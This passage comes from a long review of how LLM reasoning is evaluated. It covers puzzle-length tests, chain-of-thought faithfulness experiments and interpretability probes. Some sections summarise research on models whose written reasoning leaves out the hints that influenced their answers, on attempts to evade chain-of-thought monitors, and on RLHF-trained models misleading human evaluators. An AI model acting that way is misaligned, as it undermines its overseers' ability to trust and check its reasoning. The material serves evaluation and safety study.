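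If r is set so that this version also gives 50% at 8 disks, it gives 94% at 7 disks, 16% at 9 and 4% at 10. The drop around 8 disks is even steeper than with constant slips, although the model still uses the same method.

### Where the first error falls

A tester can learn more from the position of the first wrong move than from the score. With a constant slip rate of 0.27%, half of the failed attempts at 8 disks would go wrong by about move 106. For 10 disks the halfway point would be about move 234, and for 12 disks about 256. The typical first error comes later as the puzzle grows, then levels off. It should never come earlier in a longer puzzle. Other causes of failure would leave different traces:

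| Cause | What the tester would find |
|---|---|
| Slips at a steady rate | First errors scattered through the solution, and typically no earlier in larger puzzles |
| Slips that become more common as the text grows | Few errors at the start, then many after a certain number of moves |
| No working method | Errors within the first few moves on most attempts, even in small puzzles |
| Output limit | Correct moves up to the point where the text breaks off |
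| A switch to abbreviating or guessing in large puzzles | Lists that are too short, or first errors that come earlier as the puzzle grows |

### Apple's four puzzles

The best-known length test is *The Illusion of Thinking*, by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), a group at Apple that included several of the researchers behind GSM-Symbolic. They published it in June 2025 and revised it that November. It uses four puzzles:

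- Tower of Hanoi, with up to 12 disks in the revised version.
- Checker Jumping: N red and N blue checkers swap sides along a row with one empty space, which takes (N + 1)² − 1 moves.
- River Crossing: N actors and their N agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- Blocks World: the solver rearranges stacks of blocks, moving only the top block of a stack.

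A program checked every move and accepted any legal route to the goal. The main comparisons were between Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended reasoning, and between DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3. Each model had 25 attempts at each size and could write up to 64,000 tokens.

On small puzzles, models without extended reasoning did as well as or better than the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, and both kinds scored zero on large ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at 7 or 8 disks.

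Shojaee and colleagues concluded that these models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalise, citing three other findings. The models wrote more reasoning as the puzzles grew, but less as they approached the point where their accuracy collapsed, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them an algorithm did not help in the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make more than 100 correct moves in a 10-disk Tower of Hanoi, but went wrong around move 4 of a River Crossing puzzle that takes only 11 moves.

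The collapse is weak evidence for their conclusion. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in 18.2% of its attempts at 8 disks and none at 9. A constant error rate of about 0.67% per move would produce the 18.2% score over 255 moves, and would give about 3% at 9 disks. The chance of all 25 attempts failing would then be more than 40%.

A model that already knows how to solve the Tower of Hanoi but fails because of slips would learn nothing new from being given the algorithm. The lack of any gain may therefore be less damaging than it sounds, even though following instructions should be easier than devising a solution. Raju and Netrapalli tested this with a 10-disk puzzle, labelling the disks in random order so that a memorised list of moves would not work. Their prompt included a rule for choosing the disk: write the move's number in binary and find the last 1. Move 12 is 1100, where the last 1 is third from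 the right, so the third-smallest disk moves. Accuracy still collapsed as they asked for more moves, following the same kind of curve as in the list-reversal task.

Shojaee and colleagues reply that Checker Jumping is less familiar and that instructions didn't help there either. But the algorithm they supplied for it, printed in their appendix, is a backtracking search, which tries each possible move in turn and backs out of dead ends. A model that followed it would still have to write out the whole search, so this result is not surprising.

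The River Crossing result is much harder to explain by slips. At R1's error rate of 0.67% per move, a model would complete 11 moves without a mistake about 93% of the time. Errors around move 4 suggest that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had no working method for the puzzle or misinterpreted the rules. In a two-pair example the researchers print, it expressed doubt about what the rule meant and then flagged a safe position as a problem. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that such puzzles were rare in its training data.

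The first errors in the Tower of Hanoi also don't fit a constant chance of a slip on each move. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got past move 100 with 10 disks but failed before move 50 with 12. If that was typical of its attempts, it must have been doing something different on the larger puzzle. It may have applied its method inconsistently, as Shojaee and colleagues think, or it may have stopped working out the moves because the solution required 4,095 of them.

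### Lawsen's comment and Apple's answers

Within days, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), written mostly by Claude Opus, argued that the collapses came mainly from the design of the test. The comment contains a correction that Apple had to accept, some arguments that Lawsen later weakened, and one experiment.

The correction concerned River Crossing. With a boat that holds three, the puzzle has no solution for more than five pairs, yet the original study included larger groups and marked every attempt as a failure, which made those results worthless. Lawsen adds that models got zero for correctly recognising that these puzzles were impossible, but gives no examples of a model doing so. In the revision, Shojaee and colleagues kept only the puzzles with fewer than six pairs and pointed out that most of the models had already collapsed at three pairs, which is solvable.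 Their finding about small crossings therefore still holds.

Lawsen also argued that the Tower of Hanoi needed more text than the models could write. An early draft assumed that a model would repeat its whole list of moves at every step, which would use up 64,000 tokens at 6 or 7 disks. Readers objected that models don't do this. At Lawsen's corrected estimate of 10 tokens per move, the list for 12 disks takes about 41,000 tokens, which fits within the limit. Lawsen conceded that most models collapsed well before reaching the limit, but argued that they chose to stop. In a replication posted online, one response broke off with "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here".

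Shojaee and colleagues reply that the models made mistakes long before reaching their output limits. The first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50 with 8 disks and around move 100 with 10. This is a good answer to the claim about output limits, but a model could still have written a careless list after deciding that a careful one would take too long. That would also explain why the reasoning became shorter. Counting the failed responses that contain a remark like the one above would show how often this happened.

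They also tested whether random sampling caused the collapse. DeepSeek-R1 still failed at 8 disks at temperature zero, the setting at which a model always picks its most probable token. But the Tower of Hanoi has only one starting position for each number of disks, so 25 attempts at temperature zero should produce nearly the same text 25 times. They amount to about one attempt at a puzzle that R1 solved 18.2% of the time with sampling, and one attempt would probably fail. R1 can also still make slips without randomness, because the most probable token can be wrong.

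Lawsen asked for a program instead of a list of moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 wrote a short function to solve the 15-disk puzzle, which takes 32,767 moves. Lawsen reports very high accuracy but admits to running too few trials for a reliable figure. The result shows that the models could state the method, but it is weak evidence that they could work it out, because the program is a standard textbook exercise. Shojaee and colleagues make the same point to explain why they did not allow tools, comparing the test to an exam in which students have to integrate by hand even though software could do it.

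### Solvable crossings and shorter requests

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated the two disputed puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro, running each setting ten times. For the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time and started each new request from the position the model had reached. No response had to be long, but the model still failed consistently at about 8 disks and above.

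This is good evidence that output limits were not the main cause. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues attribute the failures partly to limits in the model's reasoning, but slips could still explain them, because the model had to get all 255 moves right and nobody corrected its mistakes between requests.

They also had two copies of the model take turns. This version began having trouble at only 4 disks, which takes 15 moves. In most attempts the copies made only legal moves but went back and forth without reaching the goal. Slips in carrying out a known solution would not look like that. The copies seem to have stopped following the plan, perhaps because each had to continue from moves it had not chosen.

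River Crossing gave the opposite result. Among puzzles that had a solution, the model reliably solved those with up to 100 pairs and a boat that held four. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat that held three.

The reason is probably that a boat for four allows a simple routine. Two pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back, and the solver repeats this until everyone is across. Every actor stays with their own agent, so no position can break the rule. For 100 pairs this takes 197 crossings. With five pairs and a boat for three, no such routine works, and the solver has to search for one of very few safe sequences. The 100-pair puzzle therefore tests whether a model can keep up an easy routine, while the five-pair puzzle tests whether it can search, a difference that the number of pairs or moves doesn't show.

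Keeping up a routine for 197 crossings also shows that how often a model slips depends on the task. In River Crossing with whole pairs, the solver only needs to know which pairs have crossed, while in the Tower of Hanoi it needs to know the position of every disk to choose the next move.

### A million moves without a mistake

If slips cause the failures, catching them should make much longer solutions possible. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, using the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They prompted a model for one move at a time and gave it only the information it needed for that move. They repeated each prompt until one answer was k votes ahead of every other, and discarded responses with warning signs such as faulty formatting.

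If a model gives the right move with probability p and there is only one competing wrong move, the right move wins a vote that requires a lead of k with probability p^k/(p^k + (1 − p)^k). If p is 99%, the model without voting would fail after about 100 moves on average. Requiring a lead of three votes reduces the error rate per move to about one in a million, which gives a 34% chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves. With a lead of four votes, the chance is about 99%.

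The system finished without an error, and Meyerson and colleagues report that fairly small models without extended reasoning were enough. So the models could make each move reliably, given the right information. But the researchers had divided up the task beforehand, and a program passed the position from one request to the next. The result is strong evidence about why long solutions fail, but not about whether a model could organise the work itself. *LEAD* (2026) likewise reports that models can carry out a long task stably only when it is divided into parts.

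### Tests of newer models

In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) extended Apple's approach to nine puzzles and newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. They grouped the puzzle sizes into levels and found that average scores fell most steeply between levels 3 and 4.

Different models did best on different puzzles. Only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 solved the Tower of Hanoi at level 4. GPT-5 Pro was far ahead on logic formulas, where it passed every level up to 6, and it also lasted longest in Checker Jumping. In River Crossing, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro held up much better than the others. A general limit on the number of steps a model can take does not easily explain these differences.

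A sudden collapse in accuracy as problems get longer can't show whether a model is matching patterns or following a real algorithm and making occasional errors. Utsho and colleagues treat the collapse as a sign of pattern matching and assume that a model with a real algorithm would get worse gradually. But they also give the formula for errors made at a steady rate and note that it leads to a sharp collapse.

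Some of their results may also reflect the grading. Nearly every model failed Sudoku at the easiest level, where the required answer was a string of 81 characters. Problems with the format could explain this as easily as poor reasoning, and only the raw responses would show which was responsible. In Checker Jumping, a checker may jump only over one of the other colour, but their published grading program checks only that the space in between is occupied, so it would accept a red checker jumping over another red one.

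*ExeWorldBench* (2026) covers models from the autumn of 2026 on a different kind of task, writing code for 3D worlds where one mechanical event has to set off the next. It reports that average scores fell steadily as the number of stages grew. At 13 stages, GPT-6 Astra and a version of Claude Fable 5.1 that used the coding tool Claude Code scored about a fifth as high as they did on short sequences. GPT-6 Astra's scores fell much less when it used Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding tool. So length still matters for strong recent models, though a longer chain of machinery may also be harder to design, and these results don't separate the two effects.

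### What to check before running the test

The dispute over Apple's puzzles could have been much shorter if the researchers had first checked a few things, the easiest being whether every puzzle has a solution. With six pairs in River Crossing, there are 4,096 ways to divide the twelve people between two banks, and the boat can be on either side. An ordinary search program can check all 8,192 positions almost instantly and show that a boat that holds three is too small.

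The tester should also work out how much text a full answer needs. Listing the moves for 12 disks takes about 41,000 tokens, which leaves only 23,000 of a 64,000-token limit for reasoning. Listing them for 15 disks would take about 328,000 tokens. The tester should count responses that stop early or abbreviate the list separately from those with a wrong move, because they need a different explanation. Asking for only part of the solution, as Raju and Netrapalli did, lets the tester vary the answer's length without changing the puzzle.

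Before testing any model, the tester can check the grader with correct solutions, solutions with one illegal move, and correct solutions in a slightly different format. The grader's criteria also have to match the prompt's instructions. Lawsen noticed that Apple's Blocks World prompt required the shortest solution, although the grader accepted any legal one. The prompt in the revised paper no longer has the word "minimum". Testers also need to report any responses they filter out. DeepSeek-R1's score of 18.2% is impossible with 25 attempts, since each would be worth 4 percentage points, but it matches 4 correct out of 22. Shojaee and colleagues removed responses in the wrong format, which may explain the difference. If some of those were refusals to write out a long list, removing them changed what the score measured.

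Finally, the tester should report scores with and without tools separately, as with the generated Sudokus. Without tools, a long Tower of Hanoi puzzle mostly measures how reliably a model carries out a known method. With tools, the test is more informative if the disks start in a jumbled but legal position, because the textbook program assumes they all start on one peg, so the model has to write a program that doesn't.

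## Judging the reasoning a model writes out

A program can check every move in a Tower of Hanoi puzzle, but most written reasoning is ordinary prose. An evaluator may want to know whether the steps are correct, whether they produced the answer, or only whether they make sense to a reader. A response can have any one of these qualities without the other two, as the invented responses below show. They answer the question of how many pens a shop has left if it starts with 6 boxes of 24 and sells 50 pens. The right answer is 94.

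| What the model writes | How it got the answer | Correct steps | Steps produced the answer | Reads well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "24 48 72 96 120 144, 94" | It had settled on 94 before writing anything | Yes | No | No |
| "24 48 72 96 120 134, 84" | It worked out each number from the one before and slipped once | No | Yes | No |
| "Six boxes of 24 pens make 134 pens. The shop sells 50 of them, which leaves 94." | It remembered 94 from a similar problem | No | No | Yes |

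Nobody could fill in the second column from the text alone, because a model that actually got 144 by adding might write exactly what the first model wrote.

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) calls written reasoning valid if each step is correct and the steps agree with one another and with the conclusion. It calls the reasoning faithful if it reflects the information the model relied on. An evaluator can check validity by reading carefully, but needs an experiment to test faithfulness.

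### Planting a hint

Since 2023, researchers have tested faithfulness by adding a hint to a question. The evaluator asks a multiple-choice question, then repeats it with a line such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B", where B is not the model's original answer. If the model switches to B, the evaluator checks whether the model's written reasoning mentions the professor.

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) ran this test on three small models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. When a hint changed the answer, the written reasoning omitted it at least 80% of the time. Hints placed in metadata, or given by marking the suggested option with black squares, almost never appeared in the reasoning.

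Zaman and Srivastava argue that a model's written reasoning can leave out a hint and still be faithful. A hint pointing to answer B might lead the model to write arguments for B, and the model might then choose B because of those arguments. The written steps would have produced the answer, but the reader wouldn't learn why they favoured B. To test whether the written reasoning affected the answer, Zaman and Srivastava took responses that had left out the hint and replaced all the reasoning with three dots. More than 20% of the answers changed in many settings, and 60% did in one. The text therefore often mattered even though it was incomplete, but in most settings the majority of answers stayed the same without it.

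They also found that sampling more responses made a mention of the hint more likely. With 16 responses per question, Gemma 3 4B mentioned the professor at least once for close to 90% of questions. But a 13% chance of a mention in each response would be enough to produce that result (1 − 0.87^16 ≈ 89%), and someone who read a single response would then usually see no mention of the hint. Sampling more responses hardly helped with the metadata and the black squares.

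An omission matters most to an evaluator who wants to catch hidden influences on a model. It matters less to one who wants to know whether the model reasons, because the test mainly shows that the text can leave out a cause and gives little evidence about questions with no hint in them.

### Damaging the steps

A more direct test is to change the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it, paraphrased it or replaced it with filler. If the answer stays the same after such damage, the steps probably did not produce it.

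In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models the first part of solutions to GSM8k problems and asked them to finish each one. In one version of the test, they changed a calculation so that its result was wrong. Each score is based on 100 problems.

| Model | Correct start | Start with a wrong calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 80% | 22% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 95% | 39% |
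| GPT-4o-mini | 98% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99% | 92% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99% | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 99% |

A model can keep the right answer after the steps are altered either because the steps don't affect its answer or because it detects and corrects the mistake, so the results don't establish that the small models' reasoning is faithful and Claude's is decorative. One altered solution contained 40 − 7 = 89. Gemini 3 Flash labelled this a typo, corrected it to 33 and reached the right total, so it had clearly used the text even though its answer did not change. In another solution, which gave 42 + 14 as 54, GPT-4o-mini halved the 54 and answered 27 instead of 28. A tester therefore has to check how each model handled the error as well as count the answers that changed.

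Aravindan and Kejriwal also removed steps and asked for the answer immediately, which lowered the average score by only 2 points. School arithmetic is easy enough for most of these models to fill in the gap. When the units were changed halfway through, for example from minutes to seconds, the average score fell by 9 points. Some of that drop may be due to the questions rather than the models, because many of them don't specify which unit the answer should be in.

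The solutions in that study came from the dataset, not from the models. *RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) placed a flawed argument for a wrong answer at the start of a model's reasoning, as if the model had written it, and let the model continue. The study used 7,186 questions and 12 open models. A model counted as faithful only if its responses were coherent both with and without the flawed argument, and the argument changed either its reasoning's conclusion or its answer. A response that abandoned the flawed argument counted as coherent only if it said what was wrong with the argument.

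By this standard, 49.7% of the results were unfaithful. Qwen3-32B did best, with 73% faithful, and Magistral-Small did worst, with 26%. Most failures were incoherent responses to the flawed argument. Some of these were what Han and colleagues call silent corrections, where the written reasoning followed the flawed argument but the final answer differed with no explanation. Faithfulness was lowest in programming (24%) and mathematics (28%) and highest in legal questions (70%).

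The scoring is too strict in one respect. A careful reasoner should spot the planted flaw, explain it and return to its original answer, but the formula counts a model that does this as unfaithful because neither its conclusion nor its answer has changed. Such cases may be especially common in mathematics, where a mistake is easier to prove. Han and colleagues report that a lack of change was a secondary cause of failure, so these cases probably don't account for most of the 49.7%, but they make the comparisons between models and subjects hard to interpret.

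### Reading the answer before the end

Evaluators can also find out when a model settles on its answer. They stop the reasoning after each sentence, insert the end-of-reasoning marker, and make the model answer at once. This gives a list of provisional answers, and after the last change in the list, further writing did not change the answer.

In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tracked how the answers of several open models changed during reasoning, ignoring changes that reversed within a few sentences. Qwen3-4B changed its answer in only 32% of cases, and it wrote an average of 760 more tokens after its answer had settled.

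That average combines very different tasks. When the model had to choose a software tool, its first answer matched its final answer 99% of the time. The figure was 67% for multiple-choice questions but only 24% for mathematics problems with numerical answers, so the model changed its answer after it began to write in about three quarters of those problems. A first guess among four options can also be right by luck, which is much less likely when the answer is a number.

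In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared an easier test with a harder one, using two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They forced the models to answer early and trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts a model's final answer from its internal activity. They also had Gemini 2.5 Flash read the text so far and say which answer, if any, the model had reached.

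On MMLU questions, which mostly require recall, the probe could predict the final answer with high accuracy from the start, long before Gemini could find it in the text. When asked what people meant by "New World Order", DeepSeek-R1 was more than 90% confident of its answer before it wrote anything, according to the probe. It then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, every method started near chance and improved gradually as the model wrote. The gap between the probe and Gemini closed much faster on MMLU, because the model already had an answer that only appeared in the text later. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between the probe's and Gemini's rates of improvement, which was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond for DeepSeek-R1, and 0.435 and 0.227 for GPT-OSS.

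The researchers also looked at remarks in which a model reconsiders, backtracks or has a sudden realisation. They write that these appear almost exclusively in responses where the probe's prediction shifts a lot, but their figures are less clear-cut. Such remarks made up 4.5% of DeepSeek-R1's steps on MMLU in ordinary responses, and 2.0% in responses where the probe was at least 90% confident throughout. A "wait" is therefore some evidence that the model had not settled on an answer, but it also appears fairly often after the model has settled on one.

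Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, tested nine open models on seven sets of problems. They compared the step at which the right answer became likely inside the network with the step at which it appeared in the text. The two measures agreed on 61.9% of steps. In 58.0% of the mismatches they detected, the internal answer had already stabilised while the model was still writing. They counted a model as committed once it gave the right answer a probability of 30%, so some models counted as committed may not have settled on an answer. However, other thresholds from 10% to 50% gave similar results.

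Their experiments on the text are better evidence. Replacing steps written after the answer had settled lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points, while replacing nearby or random steps lowered it more. Cutting the reasoning off at a step written after the answer had settled gave accuracy 7.8 points higher than cutting it off at a random step. This second comparison is less convincing because such steps tend to come later, so more of the useful reasoning remains.

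The extra writing may still serve a purpose. The model may be checking its answer, as a student might, and a check changes nothing when the answer is already right. An early answer may also be a hunch that the later steps confirm. But because these steps did not change the answer, their quality is poor evidence of how the model found it. Developers can reduce such writing through training. In *Drop the Act*, Parekh and Goyal (2026) gave models no reward for responses that contained a lot of it, and the amount fell by 11% to 100%, depending on the task, with no loss of accuracy. Penalising length alone made the problem worse.

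### When the model needs the text

*When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons et al., 2025) concludes that written reasoning tends to be informative when the model can't do the task without it. DeepSeek-R1's gradual progress on GPQA-Diamond fits this more encouraging finding. In theory, this is expected because a Transformer does a fixed amount of computation to produce each token, which isn't enough for a calculation with too many dependent steps. The model has to write down intermediate results and read them back, so other people can read them too.

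An evaluator can measure how much a test depends on written reasoning by comparing a model's scores with and without it. If the model scores 95% without reasoning and 97% with it, the written reasoning may have been unnecessary on nearly every question. If the scores are 20% and 90%, writing out the reasoning turned wrong answers into right ones on at least 70% of the questions, so the steps are worth reading closely.

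But Li and colleagues found that, across 35 combinations of model and test, written reasoning tended to raise accuracy most where its timing matched the internal answer least (a correlation of −0.42). The pattern came mainly from ProsQA, a set of planning problems. A 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 98.3% on these problems, though its timing matched on only a third of steps. A model may need its first few sentences to find a plan and then spend many more writing it out, so it would need to reason in writing even though most of the sentences were unnecessary.

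A model may also need the text for reasons that have little to do with its meaning. Stechly, Kambhampati and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Semantics* by training Transformers on problems such as finding a path through a maze, with each solution preceded by a record of the search that found it. These models did better than models trained on solutions alone, but often wrote invalid searches before correct solutions. The researchers then paired each problem with a search record from a different problem. Models trained on these irrelevant records did about as well as those trained on correct ones, and sometimes better on unfamiliar kinds of maze.

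So better accuracy with intermediate text doesn't show that a model reasons from what the text says. This supports Kambhampati's comparison of written reasoning to mumbling that jogs the memory. But the experiments don't show that a large reasoning model's English sentences are meaningless too, because they used models trained only on artificial search records, and an irrelevant record gave those models nothing to learn from its content. When Aravindan and Kejriwal changed one number in a solution, several models carried the wrong number through to the answer, so they were using what the text said.

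### Which steps matter

Even if the reasoning as a whole matters, a reader may not be able to tell which steps do. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured each step's importance by having the model continue 50 times from just before the step and 50 times from just after it, and counting how often it reached its original answer. If it did so 26 times before the step and 47 times after, the step raised the chance of that answer from 52% to 94%.

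In one geometry problem, a model wrote two sentences that both look like ordinary self-checking. In the first, it wrote that it might have made an error in the problem's setup and should check again, which changed nothing. In the second, it wrote that its error might be in the coordinates of point A, and the chance of reaching its final answer rose by 42 percentage points.

The main experiment used 180 mathematics problems and Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Du and colleagues called a step consequential if it clearly changed the chance by more than 10 percentage points. Only 1.8% of the smallest model's steps qualified. The researchers then asked language models to pick out the consequential steps from the text. Each judge's score combined the share of consequential steps it found with the share of its choices that were right. The best judge scored about a ninth of what was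 achievable given the noise in the estimates.

Judges trained for the task did much better, but mainly on responses with wrong answers. In those responses, 55% to 60% of the steps they rated in the top 0.5% for importance were consequential, close to the achievable maximum of about 61%. In responses with right answers, the figure was 8% to 16%, against a maximum of 72%. This may be partly because models often produced a wrong answer suddenly at the end, which is easy to spot.

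A step can be logically necessary without being important in this sense. If a model always works out that six boxes hold 144 pens, writing this down hardly changes its chance of success, even though the answer depends on it. A judge that marks the step as important for that reason will get its measured importance wrong. The judges were also fairly small models, so a stronger one might do better. But these results still count against using a plausible account of "the key step" as evidence of how the model got its answer.

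Du and colleagues applied the same measurement to planted hints. They gave a small Qwen3 model 100 stories about personal conflicts and asked whether each story's author was in the wrong. Without a hint, 58% of the model's responses contained at least one consequential step. When a hint suggested an answer, the model agreed with it 95% of the time, and only 15% of its responses contained such a step. So for this model at least, the hint usually determined the answer before the reasoning began.

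### Graders who are too easily satisfied

Agreement between graders doesn't mean they are right. Li and colleagues showed the text of mismatched reasoning to three language models, which agreed closely about what had gone wrong. The models labelled 82% of the cases as settling on an answer too early, but the measurements mostly indicated that the reasoning had continued after the answer had stabilised. All three models had seen the same text, which did not contain the information they needed.

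Automatic graders can also reward responses that only look like solutions. Han and colleagues applied a published reward for step-by-step reasoning to four DeepSeek models. Incoherent responses averaged 0.67 and coherent ones 0.63, so training on this reward would not favor coherent responses. A simple precaution is to include responses that look like solutions but are known to be empty or wrong, and to report how many the grader passes.

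Human evaluators can be misled too. Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied models trained on human approval. Evaluators had a few minutes to judge either a computer program or an answer to a question about a long passage. The training made the models more convincing but no more accurate. Evaluators became more likely to approve wrong answers, by about 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programs. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because training on approval favours whatever gets approved, including mistakes that are hard to find. More time and the ability to run the programs would presumably have helped.

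### Marking proofs

In mathematics, graders can ask for a complete proof and check directly whether it is valid. In *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov and colleagues, 2025), expert graders marked reasoning models' solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which require proofs. Gemini 2.5 Pro got about 25% of the marks and every other model got less than 5%, although such models were already doing well in competitions that mark only a final number. Some solutions skipped the difficult part or generalised from a few small cases. Language models gave the same proofs far higher marks than the experts did.

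Those results quickly went out of date as a measure of what models can prove. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each earned 35 of the 42 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal, with proofs written in ordinary language. In 2026, models contributed to proofs of famous open problems, some of which a computer has checked line by line. The early scores still show why an evaluator should not infer proof-writing ability from final answers.

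Unlike a plausible explanation, a valid proof is good evidence of reasoning. The model might have found the idea by some process it never wrote down, but it still had to produce a long series of steps, each following from earlier ones. A grader can check that each step follows without knowing what happened inside the model.

### The case for judging the process

Nwadike and colleagues argue that researchers should mainly evaluate how a model reaches its answers. They define reasoning as a search in which each step depends on earlier results and the solver decides when to stop. They say a test that marks only answers can't distinguish such a search from recall or a shortcut.

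One proposal distinguishes three levels of evidence: reporting answers alone, publishing the reasoning without testing it, and checking the steps. It includes two scores for the highest level. The step validity rate is the average share of valid steps per solution, and the verified solution rate is the share of solutions in which every step is valid. If every solution has 20 steps and exactly one is invalid, the step validity rate is 95% and the verified solution rate is zero.

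Where possible, they also want testers to record accuracy at several limits on reasoning length, and to change steps that ought to matter and count how often the answer changes as expected. Test makers should supply a program that generates new questions, a checker and a standard format for the steps. Every report should state the length limits, the sampling settings and any tools the model could use.

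These are sensible recommendations, but some of the scores can mislead. The verified solution rate is very sensitive to errors in the checker: a checker that wrongly rejects 2% of valid steps would pass only 67% of perfect 20-step solutions (0.98^20). The rate also penalises a model that tries a wrong approach, notices and starts again, so it suits a finished proof better than the exploratory text before it. The test of changed steps can count against a model that corrects the planted mistake, as Gemini 3 Flash did. The suggested summary of accuracy at different lengths is a simple average, so a model that had memorised every answer would get a perfect score.

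OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic withhold their models' raw written reasoning, and evaluators can't test faithfulness from a summary. This weakens the case made by Nwadike and colleagues, who prefer written reasoning to internal measurements partly because companies don't share their models' internals. Outside evaluators can still ask these models for a proof, a program or a list of moves and check that.

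Evaluators can also learn more from answers than the guide suggests, especially from answers to random samples of questions and to variants with a different correct answer. Evidence about process should help most in finding the cause of a failure and predicting performance on new kinds of question, but the guide includes no experiment that tests whether it predicts such performance. Han and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.09) between accuracy and faithfulness after controlling for differences between models and tasks, but they measured both on the same questions. A better test would take models with equal scores on ordinary questions, rank them by the validity and faithfulness of their reasoning, and check whether the scores of higher-ranked models fall less on altered or longer problems.

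## Looking for the procedure inside the model

A model's answers and written steps don't establish how it produced them, so some researchers examine the network itself. For each token, a language model passes long lists of numbers, its internal activity, through a stack of layers, and the numbers in the last layer determine the probabilities for the next token. Anyone with a copy of the model can record all of these numbers, but they have no labels, and working out what they represent is difficult.

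### Reading activity and changing it

Researchers can read a model's activity with a probe, a small classifier like the one Boppana and colleagues used to predict a model's answer before it appeared in the text. To find out whether a model's activity contains the last digit of a sum, a researcher records the activity on thousands of sums, trains a probe to predict the digit from it, and tests the probe on new sums. Another tool, the logit lens, converts a middle layer's activity directly into token probabilities, as if that layer were the last.

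A researcher can also change the activity while the model is running. Ablation switches off part of the network, usually by setting its output to zero or to an average value. Patching copies activity from one run into another. For example, the researcher runs the model on "226 − 68 =" but inserts one layer's activity from a run on "21 + 17 =". If the answer shifts from 158 towards 38, that layer carries something the answer depends on.

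A network can contain information that plays no part in its answer, so researchers can find out what the model uses only by changing its internal activity and checking whether the answer changes. Pfungst likewise had to give von Osten's signals on purpose to establish that they made the horse Hans stop tapping. A probe can also learn to add the two numbers itself, instead of finding a sum the model has already computed. A good control is to train the same probe on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing.

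Changing the network's activity can also mislead. Setting a part to zero may put the network into a state that never normally occurs, so the answer may go wrong for reasons unrelated to what that part does. And if two parts do the same job, switching off just one may not change the answer.

### Addition on a circle

The most complete account of a learned procedure comes from a very small network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2. They used 113 hours instead of 12, so 60 + 70 = 17. They trained a one-layer Transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible questions. It soon got all of these right but did badly on the rest, so it had memorised the training questions. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy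 on the rest rose to nearly 100%.

The network had learned to treat numbers as angles. It represents a number a by the sine and cosine of an angle wa, and combines two numbers with standard identities such as

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).

For each possible answer c, the network then computes cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is right. Some wrong answers also score almost 1 on a single circle, so the network adds up the scores from five circles. The numbers from 0 to 112 go around these circles 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times, respectively. An answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998 on the first circle. If all five circles count equally, its total is only about 1.4, compared with 5 for the right answer.

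Nanda and colleagues confirmed this by changing the network. Removing the five frequencies reduced its performance to chance, and removing the others improved it slightly. Replacing the network's output with a weighted sum of the five cosines also improved its predictions slightly.

The general method also developed gradually in the weights while the network still failed most new questions. Accuracy on those questions jumped only when training removed the memorised answers. An evaluator who tested the network just before the jump would have concluded that it had only memorised answers.

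This network only did addition on a clock, so it can't show what a language model does. But a related method appears in language models. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Kantamneni and Tegmark that found this method to be one of several mechanisms for addition.

### Addition by many partial rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues looked for the procedure in four ordinary language models: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, and the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3. The models had to complete short prompts such as "226 − 68 =" with a single token, so they could not write out any steps.

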